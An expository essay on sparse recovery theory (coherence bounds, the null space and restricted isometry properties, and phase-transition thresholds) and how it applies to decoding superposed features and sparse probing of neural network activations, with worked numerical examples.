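# Sparse recovery from correlated measurements, and sparse probing of neural activations

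## Two sparse recovery problems in a neural network

Sparse recovery is the problem of finding a vector with few nonzero entries from a limited number of linear measurements. It arises in statistics when a data set has more candidate explanatory variables than observations, and in imaging when a scanner takes fewer samples than the image has pixels. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use the same mathematics to identify which concepts are present in a network's internal state while it processes a given word, and to find the few internal units that suffice to predict a chosen concept. Both tasks lead to the same form of linear equation, but the quantities in it and the meaning of "correlation" differ. A theorem that settles one task may therefore be of little use for the other.

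### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In some layers a nonlinear function acts on every entry separately, and researchers call the entries of such a layer neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mostly reserve the word for these layers, because a single entry there may mean something by itself. In other layers, one could rotate the activation space and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, which would change the entries but not what the network computes.

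A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The field has no settled definition; Elhage and colleagues weigh three and hold loosely to one of them. The mathematics needs a narrower assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. Each feature j has a fixed direction dⱼ in the space of activations, and an activation vector h is approximately the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its activity fⱼ:

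h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₚdₚ, or h = Df for short.

The columns of D are the feature directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the hypothesis with a vision network: adding its activation vectors for an elephant and a pink ball gives a vector close to the one for an image that contains both. The hypothesis does not cover every feature, since *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models represent days and months on circles, which one direction and one number cannot describe.

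A space of n dimensions holds at most n mutually perpendicular directions. A network in superposition represents more than n features, so some of their directions overlap, and one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, an effect called interference. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress more than n artificial features into n dimensions and then reconstruct them. When most features were active on most inputs, the networks represented only the n most important. When features were rarely active, the networks represented more than n, with overlapping directions.

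An example with one neuron and two features shows why rarity matters. Feature 1 adds +1 to the neuron and feature 2 adds −1. Someone who reads a positive value as feature 1 and a negative value as feature 2 errs only when both are present and cancel. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each feature is present independently with probability q, this rule leaves a share q/(1 − q) of each feature's variance unexplained, about 1% at q = 0.01. The best linear formula leaves half of the variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

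A linear probe is a classifier that predicts whether a concept is present from a weighted sum of the entries of an activation vector, plus a constant. Researchers fit the weights on tokens labeled for the concept. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) fit k-sparse probes, in which at most k neurons have a nonzero weight, so a successful probe also picks out particular neurons.

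A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It maps an activation h to a longer list z = ReLU(Uh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then rebuilds the activation as D̂z + c. Training adjusts U, b, D̂ and c so that the rebuilt vector is close to h while few entries of z are nonzero. The columns of D̂ are candidate feature directions, and the entries of z are the SAE features. It is an open question in each case whether the SAE features match the features the network represents, and Shi and colleagues call them "latents" to avoid prejudging it.

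### More unknowns than equations

Both tasks use the equation y = Xβ, where y is a list of n observed numbers, X is an n × p matrix, and β is an unknown vector with p entries. Each observed number is the inner product of β with one row of X, called a measurement vector. When n is smaller than p, some nonzero vector v satisfies Xv = 0. If β fits the measurements, then β + tv also fits them for every number t, so any solution is one of infinitely many.

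Requiring sparsity can reduce the infinitely many solutions to one. Suppose β has at most k nonzero entries. Any other solution with at most k nonzero entries would differ from β by a nonzero vector v that has at most 2k nonzero entries and satisfies Xv = 0. If no such v exists, β is the only k-sparse solution.

Take three neurons and four features, with directions

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1), d₄ = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3).

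All four have length one. Suppose the activation vector is y = (2, 2, 1). The three equations are

β₁ + (2/3)β₄ = 2, β₂ + (2/3)β₄ = 2, β₃ + (1/3)β₄ = 1,

and every solution has the form (2t, 2t, t, 3 − 3t). At t = 0 feature 4 is active alone, with strength 3. At t = 1 features 1, 2 and 3 are active with strengths 2, 2 and 1, and feature 4 is absent. All other values of t make all four features active. Someone who knows that a single feature was active can therefore name it.

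Simpler methods fail here. The inner products of y with the four directions are 2, 2, 1 and 3, so reading along each direction gives three features that are not present. Choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squares gives t = 1/2, or (1, 1, 0.5, 1.5), in which all four features are again active. Small entries add very little to a sum of squares, so minimizing it spreads the activity across the features.

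Trying every possible support (the set of positions at which β is nonzero) would work for four features. With 10,000 features, ten of them active, there are about 10³³ supports to try. Basis pursuit avoids this search by selecting, among all vectors that fit the measurements exactly, the one with the smallest l1 norm ‖β‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. *Examples of basis pursuit* (Chen and Donoho, 1995) proposed it for decomposing signals into waveforms from libraries so large that the decomposition is not unique, and *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001) gave a later account. Unlike a square, an absolute value keeps the same slope all the way down to zero, so minimizing the l1 norm tends to set small entries exactly to zero. In the example, the l1 norm is 5|t| + 3|1 − t|. Its minimum is at t = 0, so basis pursuit returns feature 4 alone.

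That answer is correct only if the activity really was sparse. If features 1, 2 and 3 had been active with strengths 2, 2 and 1, the neurons would have shown the same (2, 2, 1), and basis pursuit would still have returned feature 4. Two active features are a borderline case. Features 1 and 2 at strength 2 produce (2, 2, 0), and so do feature 3 at −1 and feature 4 at 3; both solutions have l1 norm 4. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes in its model that activities are never negative, which rules out the second solution. In the 2000s, mathematicians began to prove recovery guarantees that specify how sparse β must be and what X must look like.

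Real measurements also contain noise, and then an exact fit is the wrong thing to ask for. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed minimising the squared error of the fit while keeping the sum of the absolute values below a bound. The equivalent form in common use minimises

½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁,

where a larger λ puts a higher price on activity. As λ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches that of basis pursuit. With λ = 0.3 the Lasso turns the activation (2, 2, 1) into (0, 0, 0, 2.7): the right feature, with a strength that falls short by exactly λ. This shrinkage comes with the l1 penalty, and Klindt and colleagues note that it reappears in SAEs.

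### Decoding and probing

The example was a decoding problem, in which the unknowns are the feature activities that produced one activation. Probing uses the same equation, but its terms stand for different quantities.

| | Decoding | Probing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which features are active in this activation? | Which neurons or SAE features does this label depend on? |
| Measurements (rows of X) | The n neurons | The n labelled tokens |
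| Observed numbers y | The activation vector | The labels |
| Unknowns β | The activities of the p features | The p probe weights |
| Columns of X | Feature directions | Neurons or SAE features, with one value per token |
| Meaning of k | Features active at once | Neurons or SAE features with a nonzero weight |

In decoding, an activation vector is the whole left-hand side of the equation, while in probing it is a single row of X (after a pass through the encoder, if the probe works on SAE features). In decoding, the architecture fixes the number of measurements, n, and each new activation poses a new problem with a new β. X is learned in training and isn't known, so researchers must first estimate the feature directions that form its columns. Elhage and colleagues point out that with these directions, one could use compressed sensing, the engineering name for sparse recovery, to unfold the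 activations into those of a larger network without superposition. In probing, X is recorded data, one β applies to the whole data set, and researchers can get more measurements by labeling more tokens.

Probing matches the sparse recovery problem less closely. A weighted sum of neuron values rarely equals a yes-or-no label on every token. Most of the theory assumes a linear equation with noise, but Gurnee and colleagues fit logistic regression, which predicts a probability. A probe on neurons may also have more labelled tokens (n) than neurons (p), in which case the difficulty comes from similar columns, not too few equations. SAEs, however, can have tens of millions of features, far more than the number of labelled tokens in an ordinary probing study.

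To decode each activation, sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem such as the Lasso, while an SAE uses one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Klindt and colleagues criticise sparse coding for the computation it requires, and they also describe its inference step as non-convex and NP-hard. That description is correct for finding the solution with the fewest nonzero entries. But the l1 version they write down is convex once the directions are fixed, and standard software solves it. The problem becomes non-convex when the directions have to be learned along with the activities.

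### Four meanings of correlation

Papers on sparse recovery and papers on neural networks use the word "correlated" for at least four things.

| | In decoding | In probing |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence between measurements: different rows of X resemble each other | Two neurons to which every feature contributes in nearly the same proportion | Tokens from one document, with a common topic and style |
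| Input covariance: the entries within a row vary together, as the matrix Σ records | Features 1 and 2 tend to raise the same neurons | Two neurons fire together |
| Coherence: the largest absolute cosine between two columns of X | Two feature directions at a small angle | Two neurons with nearly proportional values across the labelled tokens |
| Co-occurrence: two features are active on the same inputs | A regularity in β from one activation to the next, with no effect on X | Two concepts present on the same tokens, which makes the neurons or SAE features that respond to them vary together |

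Dependence between measurements reduces the information in a data set without changing the number of rows. A thousand tokens from ten French documents give a thousand rows, but for determining whether a text is French, they are closer to ten observations. Gurnee and colleagues face this problem when a concept applies to a whole passage. One of their remedies is to average the activations over each passage, which leaves one row per passage. However, the averaged activations can no longer distinguish a neuron for French nouns from a neuron for French verbs.

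Input covariance and coherence both describe how similar columns are. Covariance describes each pair of columns in the distribution that the rows are drawn from. Coherence is a single number for a particular matrix, determined by the pair of columns with the largest overlap. In the three-neuron example it is 2/3, because d₄ lies at about 48 degrees to both d₁ and d₂. Elhage and colleagues draw a similar contrast between coherence and the interference in their linear model, which is the sum of the squares of all the overlaps.

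Co-occurrence and coherence are easy to confuse because one can cause the other. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, "correlated features" are features that tend to be active together, like fur, ears and eyes in pictures of animals. Training placed such features at right angles when there was room and close together when there was not, and it tended to place features that never appear together in opposite directions. A small angle may therefore result from co-occurrence. Only the angle enters the equation for decoding a single activation, while co-occurrence affects how often hard-to-decode combinations of features appear.

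In a probe on neurons the two are mixed. If Σ_f is the covariance matrix of the feature activities, then the covariance matrix of the neurons is

Σ = D Σ_f Dᵀ.

Suppose the four features of the example vary independently, each with variance 1. Neuron 1 then equals f₁ + (2/3)f₄ and neuron 2 equals f₂ + (2/3)f₄. Their covariance is 4/9 and each has variance 13/9, so their correlation is 4/13, or about 0.31, even though the features are independent. If instead f₁ and f₂ had a correlation of −4/9, the neurons would be uncorrelated. A researcher who does not know D therefore cannot infer that two concepts tend to occur together in the text because two neurons are correlated, or that the concepts are unrelated because the neurons are uncorrelated.

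The researcher's choice of tokens also partly determines the input covariance of a probing problem. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the data contain politicians' names and random tokens, few of the random tokens concern other people, so the probe cannot distinguish "is a politician" from "is a person". If the data contain only names of people, the probe instead cannot distinguish "is a politician" from "is political".

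### Predicting, estimating and identifying

A sparse method can be used to predict the label, estimate the coefficients β, or identify the support. Success at one does not guarantee success at another.

Consider a probe on two neurons with variance 1 and a correlation of r = 0.95, and let the label equal the value of neuron 1. The true weights are (1, 0). A probe that uses only neuron 2, with weight 0.95, has completely the wrong support, yet it explains r² of the label's variance, about 90%, which most people would report as a success. Its squared error in the coefficients is 1 + 0.95², about 1.9, while setting both weights to zero gives an error of only 1. By contrast, the Lasso solution (0, 0, 0, 2.7) in the decoding example had exactly the right support, but its strength was 10% too low.

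Gurnee and colleagues take up a criticism made in earlier work on probing individual neurons, that such work had conflated classification quality (how well the probe predicts) with ranking quality (how well the method orders the neurons by relevance). Neuron 2 is good enough for detecting French text, but not for identifying where the network represents French.

In decoding, prediction means rebuilding the activation, which is a very weak test because every vector (2t, 2t, t, 3 − 3t) rebuilds (2, 2, 1) perfectly. The same ambiguity affects the directions when they are also unknown, so Shi and colleagues treat reading back a feature's value and recovering its direction as separate claims, each with its own evidence. They rank causal use above both. A probe can predict a property that the network doesn't use in its computation, because even a network with random weights makes many functions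 of its input linearly readable. To find out whether the network uses the property, researchers have to intervene on the activations and watch what changes.

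## Coherence and the first recovery guarantees, 2001 to 2006

Basis pursuit found the one active feature in the three-neuron example, but two active features already led to a tie. The first theorems on how many nonzero entries it can handle came from signal processing. In 2001 Donoho and Huo studied matrices that place two orthonormal bases side by side, such as spikes and sine waves. Within about two years there was a guarantee for any matrix X with columns of length one, and it uses a single number, the coherence μ. Basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector if

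k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

*The Use of Mutual Coherence to Prove ℓ1/ℓ0-Equivalence in Classification Problems* (2019) credits the theorem to Donoho and Elad and to Gribonval and Nielsen. It also notes that the condition is practical to check from the matrix alone, because computing coherence takes only about p²n operations.

### The null space property and the coherence bound

Suppose there is no noise. Every vector that fits the measurements then has the form β + v with Xv = 0. Let S be the support of β, and split v into its entries on S and its entries elsewhere, v_S and v_R. Adding v to β lowers the l1 norm on S by at most ‖v_S‖₁ and raises it elsewhere by exactly ‖v_R‖₁. So β has the smallest norm if

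‖v_S‖₁ < ‖v_R‖₁ for every nonzero v with Xv = 0.

The converse also holds. If some v violates the inequality, the vectors v_S and −v_R produce the same measurements, and v_R has an l1 norm no larger than that of v_S, so basis pursuit cannot be relied on to return v_S. The null space property of order k is this inequality for every set S of k positions, and it is equivalent to basis pursuit succeeding on all k-sparse vectors.

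In the three-neuron example, the solutions of Xv = 0 are the multiples of (2, 2, 1, −3). In absolute value, the largest entry is 3 and the others add up to 5, so basis pursuit recovers any single feature. The two largest entries add up to 5 and the other two to 3, so the property fails for k = 2. For example, (2, 0, 0, −3) and (0, −2, −1, 0) produce the same activation, and basis pursuit returns the second.

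Checking the property directly means examining every v in the null space. Coherence gives a shortcut, which the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) also takes. If Xv = 0, then the inner product of Xv with column j is zero as well. That inner product is vⱼ plus the sum of the other entries of v, each multiplied by a cosine of at most μ in absolute value. Hence

|vⱼ| ≤ μ(‖v‖₁ − |vⱼ|), or |vⱼ| ≤ μ‖v‖₁/(1 + μ).

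No single entry of a null space vector can exceed a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of the sum of the entries' absolute values, so any k entries together make up at most kμ/(1 + μ). The null space property requires this fraction to be below one half, which holds when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. In the three-neuron example, μ = 2/3, so k must be below 1.25. The bound therefore allows one active feature, which is the exact limit in this example.

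No better guarantee is possible from μ alone. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantee of Regularized ℓ1-Norm Minimization and Beyond* (2018) notes that the condition, in the equivalent form μ < 1/(2k − 1), is sharp. A regular tetrahedron illustrates this for k = 2. The four directions from its center to its corners have pairwise cosines of −1/3 and add up to zero, so activating the first two at strength 1 gives the same measurements as activating the other two at strength −1. Both activations have the same ℓ1 norm, so ℓ1 minimization cannot distinguish them, and the coherence is exactly 1/3, the bound for k = 2.

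### A condition for one support

Coherence treats all supports alike. Joel Tropp's exact recovery condition applies to a particular support S, and one can derive it from an argument in Candès and Tao (2004), *Decoding by Linear Programming*. Suppose the columns in S are linearly independent, and there is a vector w whose inner product with each column in S equals the sign of the corresponding entry of β, and whose inner product with every other column lies strictly between −1 and 1. For any β′ that fits the measurements,

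‖β′‖₁ ≥ ⟨w, Xβ′⟩ = ⟨w, Xβ⟩ = ‖β‖₁.

The inequality is strict if β′ uses any column outside S, and linear independence rules out a second solution inside S. So w certifies that β is the unique answer.

The natural candidate for w is the smallest vector with the required inner products with the columns in S. Its inner product with a column xⱼ outside S is the sum of the least-squares coefficients for predicting xⱼ from the columns in S, each multiplied by the sign of the corresponding entry of β. In the worst case, those signs match the signs of the coefficients, and the sum equals the coefficients' l1 norm. Tropp's condition requires this norm to be below 1 for every column outside S, which limits how closely the active columns can approximate an inactive one.

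Feature 4 of the example equals (2/3)d₁ + (2/3)d₂ + (1/3)d₃. The coefficients add up to 5/3, so the condition fails when features 1, 2 and 3 are active, as it should. For S = {1, 3} the coefficients are 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to exactly 1, so the condition narrowly fails again. But the null space inequality still holds (3 against 5) and basis pursuit succeeds, which shows that the exact recovery condition, though sufficient, is not necessary.

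If the coherence is μ, the coefficients have an l1 norm of at most kμ/(1 − (k − 1)μ). Requiring this to be below 1 gives (2k − 1)μ < 1, which is the earlier bound. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) states the result in this form and adds that it also covers orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that picks one column at a time. With noise, the corresponding stability theorem requires (4k − 1)μ < 1, which roughly halves the permitted k.

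### Thirty-seven features in 4,096 neurons

How small can μ be? The matrix XᵀX, which holds the inner products of all pairs of columns, has ones on its diagonal and therefore trace p. It has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, so the squares of its eigenvalues add up to at least p²/n. That sum equals the sum of all squared entries. Subtracting the p ones on the diagonal and dividing by the p(p − 1) entries off it gives the average squared cosine, and the largest cosine is at least as big as its root mean square:

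μ ≥ √((p − n)/(n(p − 1))).

This lower bound on coherence, called the Welch bound, is about 0.0135 for a layer with n = 4,096 neurons and p = 16,384 features. At that value, the recovery guarantee requires k < 37.4. Even with the best possible arrangement of directions, then, coherence guarantees recovery of only 37 features active at once, or 18 with noise.

A matrix of independent Gaussian entries does worse. At this size it has 134 million pairs of columns, and an estimate based on that number puts the largest cosine between two columns at about 0.09. (The approximation √(2 ln p/n) in Candès and Plan (2008), *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*, gives a slightly lower value, 0.07.) At 0.09, the guarantee covers about six features.

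If just two of the 16,384 directions have a cosine of 0.9, the coherence bound falls to 1.06 and guarantees recovery only for k = 1, however well spread the other directions are. Two near-duplicate neurons have the same effect in a probing problem. The exact recovery condition shows that the pair matters much less when neither of its features is active. In that case, if all other cosines are at most 0.0135, the condition still holds for up to 37 active features. When one of the pair is active, the other alone contributes about 0.9 to a quantity that must stay below 1, so the guarantee covers only about four active features.

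The figure of 37 also reflects the guarantee's poor scaling with n. When p is much larger than n, the Welch bound is close to 1/√n, so the guaranteed k grows only with the square root of n. Guaranteeing recovery of twice as many active features requires four times as many neurons. Tropp called this the square-root bottleneck.

### The restricted isometry property

Candès and Tao replaced pairs of columns with larger groups. For unit-length columns, their restricted isometry constant R_k is the smallest number for which

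(1 − R_k)‖c‖² ≤ ‖X_S c‖² ≤ (1 + R_k)‖c‖²

for every set S of at most k columns and every list of coefficients c. In other words, X nearly preserves the length of every k-sparse vector. If R_2k < 1, X sends no nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero, so a k-sparse solution is unique. Recovery by basis pursuit takes somewhat more. Candès and Tao proved that R_k + R_2k + R_3k < 1/4 suffices, and Candès later simplified the condition to R_2k < √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

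The gain over coherence comes from cancellation among the overlaps between columns. A standard eigenvalue estimate gives R_k ≤ (k − 1)μ, which adds up the overlaps as if none cancelled. In a Gaussian matrix the overlaps have random signs, so they largely cancel. For large n, the eigenvalues of X_SᵀX_S for a typical set of k columns lie between (1 − √(k/n))² and (1 + √(k/n))². With n = 4,096 and k = 37, that is roughly 0.82 to 1.20, a harmless distortion. The coherence estimate would allow a deviation of more than 3, which is too weak to show even that the columns are linearly independent.

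But R_k depends on the worst set of columns, and there are about 10¹¹³ ways to choose 37 columns from 16,384. The proof bounds the probability that a given set violates the required bound, which falls exponentially in n, and multiplies it by the number of sets, which grows roughly like exp(k log(p/k)). The product is small if n exceeds a constant times k log(p/k). So k can grow like n/log(p/k), which is far faster than √n for large n and proportional to n when k/p is fixed.

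The constant, however, was very poor. For Gaussian matrices with n/p = 1/2, Candès and Tao could prove recovery only for k/p up to 0.00023. With 1,000 measurements of 2,000 unknowns, that limit is less than one nonzero entry. In their experiments, basis pursuit worked up to about 340 nonzero entries. An experiment tests only some of the sparse vectors that the theorem covers, but that alone does not explain a gap this large. Candès and Tao described their own bounds as overly pessimistic.

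Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010), in *Compressed Sensing*, showed where most of the loss arises. They calculated sharper bounds on the isometry constants, treating stretching and shrinking separately, and inserted them into the best recovery condition then available. The resulting proof required n to be at least 317k. A geometric argument by Rudelson and Vershynin lowered this to 56k, and Donoho's analysis of polytopes, which later led to the exact recovery threshold, gave 5.9k. All three figures are for the most favorable ratio n/p. With 4,096 neurons, the guarantees cover at most 12, 73 and 694 active features, respectively. The restricted isometry guarantee therefore covers fewer features than the 37 guaranteed for an ideally incoherent matrix, even though it scales better.

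Most of the loss must lie in the step from isometry to recovery, rather than in counting so many sets of columns. Blanchard and colleagues searched numerically for the worst sets and found that their bounds on the isometry constants were less than twice the observed values. Replacing the bounds with the observed values would raise the permitted k by a factor of at most 2.5. The step to recovery loses more because a matrix can distort some sparse vectors considerably and still satisfy the null space property. The pair of columns with cosine 0.9 is an extreme case. It gives R₂ = 0.9, so the condition R_2k < 0.41 fails even for k = 1, where basis pursuit always succeeds if no two columns are parallel.

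Researchers kept using the property because it carries over to noisy data and to other algorithms, although the constants can be even worse there. *Phase Transitions for Greedy Sparse Approximation Algorithms* (Blanchard, Cartis and colleagues, 2010) obtained proven requirements of 907k, 3,124k and 4,923k for three greedy methods. A second drawback, which matters more for neural networks, is that nobody can compute R_k for a given large matrix, since that would mean checking every set of columns. The theorems rely on the matrix being drawn at random, whereas feature directions come from training.

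### Every sparse vector, or nearly every one

All these guarantees cover every k-sparse vector, so the least favorable support and signs determine how large k can be. Candès and Plan give an unfavorable example for n = 256, using a matrix of 256 spikes and 255 sinusoids with a coherence of only 0.088. A constant signal of height 1 is a combination of 16 evenly spaced spikes and 8 sinusoids, 24 terms in all, whose coefficients have an l1 norm of about 430. The same signal written as 256 spikes of height 1 has an l1 norm of only 256, so l1 minimization does not return the 24-term combination, and with noise the Lasso selects all 256 spikes. The coherence bound for this matrix stops at k = 6. Since recovery fails for this 24-term vector, the bound is at most a factor of four below the largest k for which every k-sparse vector can be recovered.

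The example depends on perfect regularity in both the positions and the signs. Tropp's *On the Conditioning of Random Subdictionaries* (first dated 2006) instead studies a random set of columns from a fixed matrix. If the rows are orthogonal and of equal length and p is at least 2n, the expected deviation of the eigenvalues of X_SᵀX_S from 1 is at most C√(μ²k log(k + 1)). With μ near 1/√n, most sets of columns are well conditioned for k up to order n/log n. The proof gives C ≈ 12, which makes the bound uninformative beyond about k = 14 in the 4,096-neuron example. Tropp acknowledges that the result improves on the older one only in quite large dimensions.

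Random signs help with the second half of the problem. The exact recovery condition guards against signs that all line up. If the signs are independent coin flips, the sum of the least-squares coefficients is typically as large as their root sum of squares, which is at most 2μ√k when no eigenvalue of X_SᵀX_S is below 1/2. A standard tail bound, applied to all the columns, then limits the probability of failure to

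2p·exp(−1/(8μ²k)),

the form in which *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* quotes Tropp's theorem. With μ = 0.0135 and p = 16,384, this is about 0.0003 at k = 37 and 4% at k = 50. The improvement at this size is real but modest. In larger problems it is the difference between √n and n/log p.

Candès and Plan extended the average-case argument to the Lasso with noise. They assume that all supports of size k are equally likely, that the signs are random, and that μ is below a constant divided by log p. For Gaussian matrices, k may then be of order n/log p. The Lasso's squared error in predicting Xβ is within a factor of order log p of the error achievable with the support known. With high probability, the Lasso also finds the exact support if every nonzero entry exceeds 8σ√(2 log p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This threshold is 35σ for p = 16,384,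 though they say that stricter assumptions lower it toward 4.4σ.

Low coherence is still needed when the sparse vector is random. Suppose two columns have cosine 1 − ε and coefficients 1/ε and −1/ε. Their combined signal has squared length 2/ε, which is large for small ε, but its inner product with either column is only ±1, so a Lasso with a penalty larger than 1 can easily miss both. Candès and Plan build a matrix out of many such pairs and show that the Lasso then fails with substantial probability even on random sparse vectors. They advise removing redundant columns first, for instance by clustering. Tropp gives the example of a matrix with two copies of the same orthonormal basis, where a random set of a few times √n columns will usually contain some column twice.

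Schnass (2026), in *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary*, keeps the redundant columns and restricts the supports instead. She draws random sets of k columns and discards any set in which two columns have a cosine above a cutoff. The remaining sets are well conditioned with high probability for k up to order n/log p, even if the whole matrix is highly coherent. The theorem concerns conditioning, which is only part of what l1 recovery needs, and with its constants it guarantees nothing for a layer of 4,096 neurons.

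It is also doubtful that real activations would meet its assumption that features with similar directions are not active together. Training tended to produce the opposite in the crowded toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

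## The exact recovery threshold for independent measurements, 2005 to 2014

The guarantees of Candès and Tao fell far short of what basis pursuit achieved in their own experiments. In 2005 David Donoho and Jared Tanner published a series of papers that closed this gap for matrices with independent Gaussian entries. They let p grow while keeping δ = n/p and ε = k/p fixed. For each δ they found a threshold for ε, below which basis pursuit recovers almost every k-sparse vector and above which it recovers almost none. At δ = 1/2 the threshold is ε = 0.193. With 1,000 measurements of 2,000 unknowns, this is 386 nonzero entries, a little more than the roughly 340 at which basis pursuit had still succeeded in Candès and Tao's experiments.

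### Counting faces

The first proof came from the geometry of polytopes. The vectors whose l1 norm is at most 1 form a solid called the cross-polytope, which is a square in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. In p dimensions it has 2p corners, one for each entry and sign. A k-sparse vector of norm 1 lies on the face whose k corners match its support and signs. Multiplying by X flattens the solid into n dimensions, and some faces end up in the interior. If the face containing β ends up there, some other vector with a smaller norm gives the same measurements, and basis pursuit returns the wrong answer. The share of support-and-sign patterns that basis pursuit recovers therefore equals the share of faces that stay on the surface. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (Donoho and Tanner, 2009) restates this lemma.

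In the three-neuron example, the four features give a cross-polytope with 24 edges, one for each pair of features and each choice of two signs. After the projection into three dimensions, 16 of these are still edges, so basis pursuit recovers two thirds of all two-feature patterns. For example, it succeeds when features 1 and 4 are both active with positive strength, and fails when their signs differ.

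For large Gaussian matrices, Donoho and Tanner proved that the surviving share tends to 1 below the curve and to 0 above it.

### The descent cone and its statistical dimension

*Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) derives the same threshold with a shorter argument that also applies to any convex function in place of the l1 norm. The argument starts from the descent cone of β, the set of directions in which a small enough step from β does not increase the norm. Basis pursuit recovers β if and only if the null space of X meets this cone only at zero. For the l1 norm, this is the comparison behind the null space property, made for one support and one set of signs, so the sizes of the nonzero entries do not affect the threshold.

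The null space of a Gaussian matrix is a uniformly random subspace of dimension p − n. If a given cone were itself a subspace of dimension D, we could determine whether the null space intersects it beyond the origin by counting dimensions. In three-dimensional space, a random plane and a random line meet only at the origin, while two planes always share a line. In general, two random subspaces share a line when their dimensions add up to more than p.

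Amelunxen and colleagues extended this rule to cones. Draw a vector g of p independent standard Gaussian numbers, find the point of the cone nearest to g, and average the squared length of that point over many draws. The average is the cone's statistical dimension D. For a subspace it equals the ordinary dimension, and for the cone of all nonnegative vectors it equals p/2. Amelunxen and colleagues proved that a random subspace of dimension p − n almost certainly misses the cone if (p − n) + D is clearly below p, and almost certainly hits it if the sum is clearly above p. The transition is therefore at

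n = D.

"Clearly" means by a margin of order √p. The band is this narrow because, for a cone with flat faces, the nearest point to g lies inside a face whose dimension has mean D and varies only slightly from draw to draw. Goldstein, Nourdin and Peccati proved in *Gaussian Phase Transitions and Conic Intrinsic Volumes* (2014) that, under a mild condition, this variation follows a bell curve in large problems. That fits Donoho and Tanner's experiments, in which the success rate fell from one to zero along the corresponding S-shaped curve.

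### The formula

Computing D for the l1 norm uses the polar cone, which consists of every vector that has no positive inner product with any vector in the original cone. The squared length of the projection of g onto a cone equals the squared distance from g to the polar cone. For the descent cone at β, the polar cone consists of the vectors whose entries equal a·sign(βᵢ) on the support of β and lie between −a and a elsewhere, for some a ≥ 0.

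Hold a fixed for the moment. On the support, the squared distance is (gᵢ − a·sign(βᵢ))², with mean 1 + a². Off the support, an entry of g contributes only if it exceeds a in absolute value, and the mean contribution is 2[(1 + a²)Φ(−a) − aφ(a)], where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of falling below a given value. Adding up the entries and choosing the best a gives the threshold:

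δ = minₐ { ε(1 + a²) + 2(1 − ε)[(1 + a²)Φ(−a) − aφ(a)] }.

Strictly, the best a depends on the draw of g. Amelunxen and colleagues showed that using the same a for every draw overstates D by at most 2√(p/k). This is under eight measurements for the layer of 4,096 neurons discussed below.

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero turns the minimum into an explicit curve. Huang (2021), in *LASSO risk and phase transition under dependence*, writes it as

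δ = 2φ(a) / (a + 2φ(a) − 2aΦ(−a)),

ε = (2φ(a) − 2aΦ(−a)) / (a + 2φ(a) − 2aΦ(−a)).

Each value of a gives one point.

| a | δ = n/p | ε = k/p | k/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.786 | 0.442 | 0.562 |
| 1 | 0.415 | 0.143 | 0.344 |
| 1.3 | 0.246 | 0.065 | 0.266 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.0084 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.00025 | 0.086 |

A layer with n = 4,096 neurons and p = 16,384 features has δ = 0.25, which corresponds to a ≈ 1.29 and ε ≈ 0.067. The threshold is about 1,095 active features, about thirty times the 37 that coherence could guarantee for an ideal arrangement of directions. The threshold falls slowly as features are added. For small δ, k/n is close to 1/(2 ln(1/δ)), so n has to be about 2k ln(p/n). With a million features (2²⁰) in the same 4,096 neurons, the threshold is still about 370 active features.

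At this size, the theorem of Amelunxen and colleagues guarantees a 99% success rate if n exceeds D by about 890, which allows at most about 770 active features. The actual transition is much narrower. In the Gaussian experiments of Donoho and Tanner, the width of the transition in k/n shrank in proportion to 1/√p. Extrapolating their figures to p = 16,384 gives a drop in the success rate from 90% to 10% as the number of active features rises by about 50.

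### Replicas and message passing

Two other groups arrived at the curve in 2009 without using polytopes. Kabashima, Wadayama and Tanaka (2009), in *A typical reconstruction limit of compressed sensing based on Lp-norm minimization*, used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. They treated the l1 norm as an energy and basis pursuit as the search for the lowest-energy vector that fits the measurements. The typical minimum depends on the average, over random X and β, of the logarithm of a sum over states. That average is hard to calculate directly, so they calculated the average of the sum's m-th power for whole numbers m, as if there were m copies of the system, and extrapolated to m = 0.

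The extrapolation has no general proof, and it also requires an assumption that all copies behave alike. Kabashima and colleagues checked that the solution for the l1 norm is stable when small differences between the copies are allowed. Their result is the relation

δ = ε + 2(1 − ε)Φ(−a),

with a again in the role it has in Huang's formula. For ε = 0.5 it gives δ = 0.83129. They tested this on tiny problems, with p from 10 to 30 and a million trials at each size, and extrapolated to a limit of 0.83165. The same calculation puts the threshold for least squares at n = p, so minimizing the sum of squares gains nothing from sparsity. For a search over all supports it gives n = k, the best conceivable, but there the stability check fails.

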